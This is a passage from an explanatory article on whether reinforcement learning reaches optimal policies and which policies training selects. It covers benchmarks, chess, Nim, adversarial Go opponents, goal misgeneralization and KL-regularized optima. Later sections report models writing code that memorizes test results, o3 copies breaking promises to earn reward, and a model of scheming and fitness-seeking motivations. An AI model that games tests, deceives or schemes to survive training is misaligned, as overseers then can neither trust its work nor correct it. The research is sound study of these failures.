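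Q-learning with a neural network has all three parts of the deadly triad: the network approximates the values, the training targets contain its own estimates, and it learns about the policy that takes the highest-valued action from data that also include exploratory actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron, Strub and colleagues, 2018) notes that several successful algorithms combine all three, so the combination can diverge but does not always. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) reports that gradient TD methods remove the divergence in Baird's example.

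An algorithm that doesn't diverge may still fail to converge. Gordon proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of SARSA(0), an on-policy relative of Q-learning, stay within a bounded region but may oscillate inside it. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* lists cases in which value-based methods diverge or oscillate between the best and worst possible policies, even with unlimited training and shrinking step sizes.

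### Convergence with shared features and wide networks

When GRPO trains a language model, it scores complete answers, so it doesn't bootstrap. But shared parameters can still make GRPO and other policy gradient methods converge to a suboptimal policy. Suppose actions A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and 0.5, and a single parameter $\theta$ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, 1 and $e^{\theta}$. If C starts with a probability above two-thirds, raising $\theta$ increases the return, so gradient ascent moves towards always choosing C. With a separate parameter for each action, it would eventually converge to always choosing A from the same starting probabilities.

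In this example, one feature orders the actions A, B, C, but their rewards order them A, C, B. If the two orders matched, gradient ascent would reach A from any starting point. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) studies when such orderings guarantee that policy gradient reaches the best action. It notes that, without assumptions about the features, there can be exponentially many suboptimal peaks. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that, in problems with a single state, policy gradient can converge to the best action even if the features can't represent the rewards exactly.

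*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves that, with continuous states and actions, the shortfall shrinks exponentially with training time, as $e^{-Ct}$ for some positive $C$. The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitesimal steps and fixed features that can represent the action values up to a constant for each state. It also changes the objective by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. With two actions whose rewards differ by 0.1 and a bonus weight of 0.1, the optimal policy for this objective picks the better action only 73% of the time.

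Some proofs cover neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Liu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which TRPO, a method related to natural policy gradient, finds a near-optimal policy with a network. Such proofs typically require extremely wide layers. As the layers get wider, each weight has to move less during training, until the network behaves almost like a linear model with random features fixed at the start. For the proofs to apply, those features must be rich enough for the task. Practical networks change their features substantially as they learn, which is much of the reason for using them, and these proofs don't cover that case.

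### What a guarantee in the limit implies

Where the tabular theorems apply, the learner's value estimates become accurate in every state. A good average score doesn't guarantee this. The greedy policy can be optimal before the estimates are exact, so a theorem about what optimal agents do when they face shutdown would then apply to the trained policy, if the learner had faced that choice often enough.

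But the theorems give no bound on how long convergence takes, and a run that has stopped improving may still be far from the optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of 102 states with four actions in each, where only one action leads forwards and the only reward is at the far end. If a policy moves forwards less than a quarter of the time in every state, its exact gradient is at most about one trillionth, while its regret is at least 12.6. The training curve would look flat, just as it would at the optimum.

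Training can also succeed where the guarantees don't hold. In the worst case, the number of attempts needed to learn by random exploration grows exponentially with the length of the task. But Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) point out in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that this worst case is a poor predictor of how deep reinforcement learning performs in practice. Whether training a neural network reaches a near-optimal policy therefore has to be measured for each task.

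## How close deep reinforcement learning comes to the optimum

Measuring a policy's regret requires knowing the best possible return, and nobody knows that for most tasks that call for a neural network. But a computer can solve short video-game levels exactly, chess with only a few pieces left has a complete solution, and Nim has a simple rule for perfect play. In larger games, an opponent that reliably beats a program proves that the program isn't optimal.

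### Benchmark tasks with exact solutions

In 2023, Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset called BRIDGE from 155 common test tasks for deep reinforcement learning: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds. The tasks are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. A program listed every state of each task, often millions of them, and calculated the optimal return.

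The researchers then trained two standard algorithms on each task for 5 million steps: DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, and PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO reached an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 tasks, DQN did so in 117, and at least one of the two did so in 119.

These figures are a historical benchmark. Both algorithms were already several years old, and 5 million steps is a short run, so longer training might have solved more of the tasks. The count also doesn't show how far the failures fell short. "Optimal" here means earning the highest possible return from one fixed starting state. A memorized sequence of actions can do that in a deterministic task, so an agent that succeeds may still choose badly in other states.

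PPO's successes followed a surprising pattern. Suppose an agent scores each action by the average return from taking it and then acting completely at random until the end of the episode. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action that scores highest on this crude test is optimal.

| Greedy choice over random play | PPO optimal | PPO not optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

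PPO solved 77% of the tasks where the crude test works and 29% of the others.

The test works for the sorting machine. If the machine picks each speed half the time, Working has a value of 6.15. Sorting slowly once and then acting at random is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6.15 = 6.54, while sorting fast once is worth 3 + 0.45 × 6.15 = 5.77. Slow sorting has the higher value, as it does under optimal play.

The test fails when a good outcome takes several precise steps. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or step onto a narrow bridge, where it earns 10 points if it chooses correctly between two actions five times in a row and nothing otherwise. Random play succeeds once in 32 tries on average, so stepping onto the bridge looks worth only 0.31 points. The agent chooses correctly if it compares all sequences of three actions and assumes random play only after that. The best sequence steps onto the bridge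 and makes two correct choices, leaving three to chance, so it is worth 10/8 = 1.25 points, more than the 1 point available now.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this idea into a measure of difficulty, the effective horizon:

$$H = k+\log_A m$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions and $k$ is the number of steps the agent plans before assuming random play. For each sequence of $k$ actions, the agent averages the returns of $m$ random continuations, where $m$ is the smallest number that gives it at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ over all choices of $k$. In an episode of $T$ steps, the agent makes $T$ decisions. For each decision it tries $A^k$ sequences $m$ times, and each try takes $T$ steps. The total is $T^2A^{H}$ steps, whereas the worst case for any algorithm is about $\tfrac12 TA^{T}$.

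Learning to play the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, would take about 10²⁵ steps in the worst case. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the estimate to about 180 million. That is still over a hundred times too high, since PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. A cut-off based on the effective horizon still correctly predicted PPO's success or failure on 86% of tasks in the dataset, compared with 63% for the worst-case formula and 61% for always predicting success.

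A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), made the same tasks random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. An agent can no longer rely on a memorized sequence of actions, because it doesn't know which states it will reach. PPO solved 96 of these tasks and DQN solved 76. The paper also introduced SQIRL, an algorithm that explores only by acting at random, fits a neural network to the results and plans at most five steps ahead. SQIRL solved 69 tasks. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed.

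This suggests that deep reinforcement learning often finds an optimal policy because the task needs little planning, and the long tasks that matter most for AI safety may need more. The counts of solved tasks may also be slightly too high. A task counted as solved once the average return over 100 episodes reached the optimum, and each run had up to 500 chances to pass, so a slightly suboptimal policy could sometimes have passed by luck.

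### Chess endgames

Chess tablebases give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Such programs learn by playing against themselves. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses this output to choose which continuations to explore. Training then moves the network's suggestions towards the moves the search selected, and its estimates towards the results of the games.

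The researchers tested two versions of the network on six four-piece endgames, about 20.6 million positions in all. They kept only positions where a mistake was possible, meaning a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (after 60 updates) | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
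| Strong (best version up to May 2021) | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

With search, the strong version made a mistake in about one position in 29,000, and it played every three-piece position correctly. The test covered every relevant position, not only those that arise in normal games, and the result is strong evidence that training can come very close to the optimum. But the program still wasn't perfect with four pieces, and a game of chess starts with 32.

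More search usually corrected the network's mistakes, though sometimes slowly. In one position, both the network and the search preferred a king move that threw away a win, and the program needed about 12,000 search steps to switch to a winning move. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. Of those positions, 92.5% came after the same move.

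No tablebase covers positions with many pieces, but if two evaluations contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in Leela, whose evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling rights can't change who is winning. But it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 randomly generated positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate fell to zero.

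Eight times as much search reduced contradictions only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradiction bigger found up to nine times as many severe cases as random sampling did, so a random test can greatly understate how often a program fails when something is steering it towards its weak points. These figures aren't error rates for Leela's play, because a wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a wrong move.

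### Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. The player to move is in a losing position exactly when every column has an even number of ones. Heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 meet this condition, so a player who faces heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 wins by removing the whole heap of 9.

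Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and compared it with this rule.

| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Positions where the network picked the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 90% |
| The same plus 11 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| The same plus 11 and 13 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

Even with seven heaps, the program kept getting better at beating its earlier versions for some time, while its choice of moves stayed close to random when judged against the rule. Its win rate alone therefore overstated how much it had learned.

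Search didn't always help, even in the smallest game. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8, which loses. After 4.2 million search steps, in a game with only 3,840 positions, the program had tried the winning move about nine times and still hadn't chosen it. The search mostly explores moves to which the network gives a high probability, so it can fail to correct the network when one of those moves loses.

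Zhou and Riis used a small network and don't rule out that another AlphaZero-style program could master Nim. But their result shows that training can fail to find a solution even when the task is simple for people or the solution is short.

### Opponents that superhuman Go programs lose to

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained much like AlphaZero, and it plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat a fixed copy of it. This adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

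Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo misses until it is too late. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

A program's exploitability is how much more its most effective opponent can win against it than against perfect play. If both sides play each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees winning at least half the games. KataGo can beat every professional, but it won fewer than 3% of its games against the adversary. That is at least 47 percentage points below what perfect play guarantees, and the largest possible shortfall is 50, so KataGo is almost as exploitable as a program can be.

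In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of training games from positions that contain the trap. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.

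They also alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary in turn. The final version beat all but the last of these adversaries nearly every time. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and the ring attack still worked.

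These defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more deeply. But each time, training mainly removed the errors that the current opponents exploited. People can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, whereas the trained networks remained vulnerable to slight variations of it.

Zhou and Riis distinguish between champions, which get the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, and experts, which play optimally in every position that can arise. For example, suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. Taking both counters from the larger heap wins, because every later move is forced, so an agent that has memorized this opening is a champion. An expert would also have to know to take only one counter from the heap of two when there are 57 heaps of one. That requires telling whether the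 number of single counters is odd or even, which the champion never needs to do.

A champion has zero regret from the starting position, and an expert has zero regret from every position. KataGo is neither, since the adversary beats it in ordinary games from the start. Beating every known opponent doesn't make an agent a champion, because those opponents may all fail to look for the same weakness.

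### Language models

When a program can check the answers, an optimal policy gets every question right. A model's gap to the optimum is therefore the share of its answers that are wrong, as long as every question has a correct answer the model could write. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning closes that gap by teaching a model to solve new problems or only by making it more reliable at giving answers it could already find.

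Researchers test this with pass@k, which lets a model try each problem $k$ times and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves one and never solves the other. With a single attempt, the average score rises from 2% to 50%. With 256 attempts, the original model scores over 99% and the trained one still scores 50%.

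Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. They concluded that current training mostly sharpens existing abilities. Two other groups disputed this in replies the same year. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for longer on more varied tasks and reported solutions to problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Wen, Liu and colleagues argued that pass@k gives too much credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning, and found that trained models did better when the reasoning also had to be correct.

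These results are compatible if the effect depends on the tasks and the length of training. Sharpening also brings a model closer to the optimum, since an optimal policy has to be right every time. But sharpening can't help with problems the model never solves, because training then has no successful answer to reinforce.

If a coin toss decides whether each answer earns a reward, all policies have the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal and the exact policy gradient is zero. Yet several groups have found that training with such random rewards can make models better at mathematics.

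Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* using OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers publish copies saved at different points in its pretraining. The researchers trained these copies on newly generated arithmetic problems, rewarding them either for correct answers or at random.

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Starting accuracy | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
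|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | – | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of general pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Soon after a switch to more selective data | 13.5% | – | 26.8 points |

The last figure is an average of eight very different runs. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the rest did much worse. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Only three copies gained more than 10 points on average, so random rewards are an unreliable way to improve a model.

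One proposed explanation is that the test problems had leaked into the pretraining data, but this can't fully account for gains on newly generated problems. Another is that a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the same answers and the same random rewards. The later copy gained more on average, by 4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of answers and by 13.7 against 2.9 with the other. Something about the starting model other than the answers it produces must therefore affect the gains. The prompt also matters. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one copy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

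So a rise in accuracy after reinforcement learning isn't always progress towards the optimum of the training reward, since random rewards leave no such progress to make. The rise can come from the way updates disturb a model that already has most of what the task requires. This supports the sharpening view for some models, but correct rewards can do much more. At the end of general pretraining, they added 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 for random rewards. Mao and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, so their results don't show whether the larger gain involved new abilities.

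The score before training is also a poor guide to how close training will get to the optimum. Two copies of OLMo 2 began at 3.5%. With the same rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

### Where the remaining errors come from

Errors tend to be more common in rare states. In endgames with a queen against a rook, Haque and colleagues grouped positions by how many moves away checkmate was, and found that Leela's network made more mistakes in the groups with fewer positions. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, found a similar pattern in the same endgame. Only about 5% of the positions they tested were draws, and Leela's network, without search, chose wrongly in 4.6% of those draws but in only 0.8% of the wins. Neither team counted how often each kind of position came up in training, so the link between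 errors and rarity in training is plausible but indirect.

Errors of this kind matter most for the theorems about shutdown, because few training tasks include a choice about it.

Poor exploration can keep a state rare however long training lasts. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this causes KataGo's weakness. A program that only plays against itself meets an opponent with the same weaknesses, so neither side discovers the ring attack. The same thing happened to DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, and it happens to language models on tasks they never solve by chance. More training of the same kind may not help, but a different opponent, starting position or set of tasks might.

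Limited representation is harder to separate from the other causes. Nim is difficult for a network partly because changing one heap by a single counter can reverse the result. Half of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, but all the Nim heaps except one may give none, so a network benefits little from learning only part of the rule.

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to check this explanation. In the first, they replaced the network with a table for the five-heap game. With the table, the program chose the right move about 80% of the time, about twice as often as with the network, but it was no better at judging who was winning. In the second, they kept the network and changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds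 of training. These results suggest that the network's difficulty with the odd-and-even rule is a major cause. But the program still chose the wrong move about a fifth of the time with the table, so representation can't be the whole explanation even in a game with 3,840 positions.

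## Which of many equally good policies training selects

If two policies earn the same return in every training situation, the training score is no basis for choosing between them, however differently they behave in other situations. Researchers call this underdetermination, or underspecification.

An agent moves left or right through a corridor of five cells, one of which contains a coin. It sees its own cell and the coin's cell, stays where it is if it walks into an end wall, and finishes when it reaches the coin. In training, the agent always starts in cell 1 and the coin is always in cell 5, so the agent meets only four situations and must go right in each. Putting the coin in any of the other four cells, and the agent in a different cell from the coin, gives 16 more situations that never occur in training. A deterministic policy can go either way in each of these, so $2^{16}$ = 65,536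 policies perform perfectly in training.

Exactly one of the policies with a perfect training record reaches the coin from every situation. Another always goes right, and it disagrees with the first in 10 of the 16 new situations, the ones where the agent stands to the right of the coin. If training also includes episodes with the coin in cell 4, starting from every other cell, always going right fails from cell 5, but 4,096 policies still have a perfect record.

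A table would learn nothing about the remaining coin positions, but a network generalizes to them. How it generalizes depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training method more likely to find some solutions than others that fit equally well. The shutdown theorem of Krakovna and Kramar assumes that training has no such bias among goals and picks one uniformly at random from all those that fit the training rewards. In experiments, the selection is far from uniform.

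### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and pits to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

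Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new setting, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what the training reward was for. If the agent started falling into pits, that would instead be a capability failure.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It missed the coin in about 41% of them. This figure understates the problem, because a character running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident. A script that picked at random among three rightward moves missed it in 44.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

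Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so detecting it gave the agent no extra information.

PPO trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates the value of each state, and the two can generalize differently. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a reward for coins. Its critic gave the highest values to states at the end wall, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy went straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the policy had learned to move right, even though the critic valued the wall.

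Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the problem. Placing it randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and doing so in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. When the coin isn't always at the wall, running right no longer earns full reward, and going to the coin is probably the simplest rule that does. A little variety wasn't enough in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

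In another maze, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network, the images or the training method.

### A tie that varied training may not break

Language models can face a harder version of this problem. Suppose a grader always rewards answers that do what the developers want. A model that does what the developers want will then behave identically in training to a model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward, as long as those predictions are correct. Making the training more varied would not reveal the difference, as moving the coin did.

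Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. After further training on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, a late copy broke an explicit promise 87% of the time in order to finish. When the documents instead described a grader that rewards honesty, it did so 9% of the time. The gap was much smaller for a copy from earlier in the run.

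### What the starting model contributes

A language model enters reinforcement learning with strong habits from pretraining, and these can decide between answers that earn the same reward. A penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the effect exact. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model, or reference policy, gives to answer $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the answer's reward. Training then aims to maximize

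$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

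If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel in the ratio of their probabilities, so that ratio is the same as in the reference policy. Suppose a starting model writes a genuine solution to a programming problem 8% of the time, code that merely memorizes the expected test results 2% of the time, and wrong code the other 90%. Both kinds of passing code earn a reward of 1, and wrong code earns 0.

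| | Genuine | Memorized | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 36.1% | 9.0% | 54.9% |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.2$ | 75.4% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.04% |

Genuine solutions remain four times as common as memorized ones in every row, but this ratio holds only when both earn the same reward. If memorized code earned 1.1, perhaps because it runs faster, its odds relative to genuine solutions would rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is 2.7, and genuine solutions would still be more common. With $\beta=0.02$ the factor is 148, and memorized code would be 37 times as common as genuine solutions.

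An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, works like a KL penalty with a reference policy that gives every answer the same probability. At the optimum, answers with equal reward are equally likely, whatever the starting model preferred. A kind of answer that comes in more versions therefore gets more total probability. If 1,000 different programs solve the problem properly and 10 memorize the tests, the proper solutions get 99% of the probability that goes to passing code.

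With neither term, any mixture of genuine and memorized code is optimal, so the result depends on the path training takes. Suppose each of the three kinds of answer has its own parameter and training follows the exact policy gradient. The update to each parameter is proportional to the answer's current probability. Genuine solutions start out four times as common as memorized ones, so their parameter at first rises four times as fast. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, genuine solutions are about 88 times as common. Natural policy gradient removes the factor of current probability from the update and would keep the ratio at four. The two standard algorithms therefore produce noticeably different policies from the same starting model and rewards, with almost no difference in return.

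Exploration also affects which policy training selects, because training can't reinforce an answer the model never tries. Early penalties for a crude trick can stop a model from ever trying a subtler version that would have worked.

Pretraining also contributes more than a list of likely answers, as the random-reward experiments with OLMo 2 showed.

### Simplicity and the volume of solutions

Many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. If some functions correspond to far more settings than others, a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training data will usually compute one of the common functions. According to the volume hypothesis, this is most of the reason neural networks generalize well. Among the settings that fit, those that also do well on new examples would take up much more of parameter space than those that don't. The rival explanation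 is that gradient descent itself is biased towards solutions that generalize.

A policy with two weights shows how the two explanations can differ. It goes right if $w_1c+3w_2$ is positive, where $c$ is 1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. The 3 is a constant input that represents the scenery accompanying every reward. In training the coin is always to the right, so any weights with $w_1+3w_2>0$ fit perfectly. If both weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, five-sixths of the pairs that fit still go right when the coin is on the left. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero *always* ends with such a policy, because every update adds a multiple of (1, 3) to the weights, which keeps $3w_2$ larger than $w_1$.

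The starting weights affect which policy training selects. If they are large and random, many pairs fit the data before training begins, and gradient descent barely changes those pairs, so its results will look much like random draws.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two processes on real networks. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of data. The researchers trained a network about a million times on the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits, to tell odd digits from even ones, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images. The network could in principle produce any of the $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible labellings, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the runs.

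The researchers used a mathematical approximation for very wide networks to estimate which labellings would result from randomly drawing parameters that fit the training data. Random draws favoured the same few labellings as SGD, with an average error of 1.6%, compared with 1.9% for SGD. The more likely labellings also tended to be simpler, meaning that fewer images lay close to a boundary between the two answers. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the main bias is present before training starts and that the choice of optimizer makes a smaller difference.

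Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew random weights until they found a network that classified every training example correctly. With few training examples, networks found this way did about as well on new examples as networks trained by SGD. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, argue that this result comes from the way common networks turn weights into functions. They reproduced it with a different loss function, but not with an architecture they had designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

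Peleg and Hein (*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, 2024) traced the match between guessing and SGD to Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, which were much larger than usual. From those weights, SGD fitted the training examples quickly and then almost stopped. In one test, with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, guessed networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images and SGD averaged 83.6%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessed networks, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number leaves the classification unchanged. Widening the networks also improved SGD's results but hardly changed those of guessing, a difference that is hard to explain by volume alone.

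Guessing weights is practical only with very few examples, because the chance of a perfect fit falls sharply as examples are added. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) handled more examples by using a method from statistical physics that estimates how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks were small, and every weight was either 1 or −1. For the simplest network, on images of all ten digits, they found the following accuracies.

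| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The experiments tested three networks on two sets of images. In all six combinations the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30, though in one it grew again between 300 and 600. With 600 images, gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points ahead. This explains much of the disagreement between the earlier results, since Peleg and Hein used a handful of images and Mingard and colleagues used thousands. The experiments don't show how much the optimizer matters for a large language model, which has ordinary weights and a very different task.

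*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that random choice can also generalize in deep networks with continuous weights. It considers a network of width $W$ and depth $D$, drawn at random from all those that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data, the large network's error rate is at most about $wdWD/n$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because the small network fits inside the large one in so many ways that the weight settings that reproduce it make up most of the volume. With $w=4$, $d=3$, $W=100$ and $D=10$, $wdWD$ is 12,000, while the large network has over 90,000 parameters.

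All this work measures generalization to new examples of the same kind as the training data. Madhow and Wang's theorem assumes such examples, and the experiments use new images from the same collections. Moving the coin in CoinRun instead tests a network on levels unlike those it trained on. A bias towards simple functions helps when the intended function is the simplest one that fits the training data, but in the original CoinRun levels "go right" was probably simpler than "find the coin". Whether the bias comes from volume or from gradient descent, it could therefore make a network consistently wrong in new situations, even though it makes the network reliable on familiar data.

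### Selection among motivations

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motivations training is likely to leave in an advanced AI system. They think of the system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose actions lead to high reward. A pattern's fitness is how much its behaviour in training causes it to have influence in deployment.

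Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motivation can be maximally fit in this setting.

| Motivation | Aim | Why it earns high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or influence after deployment, for its own sake | Reward leads to influence |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that influence after deployment would serve | It needs to survive training first |
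| Kludge | Several narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | The right mixture earns maximum reward |

The table leaves out the policy of doing what the developers intend because rewards are usually flawed. If one of the tests is wrong, a policy that writes correct code fails it and gets less reward than the other three policies. Developers can improve the tests, or they can change the instructions during training so that exploiting a faulty test counts as following them.

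The three motivations produce the same behaviour in training but could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which the final odds depend on both the prior odds and the evidence. If the motivations are equally fit, selection multiplies the odds of each by the same factor, so the prior determines which is most likely, just as the reference policy determines the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards. An intended motivation with slightly lower fitness could also survive if its prior odds are high enough, because training rarely optimizes behaviour fully.

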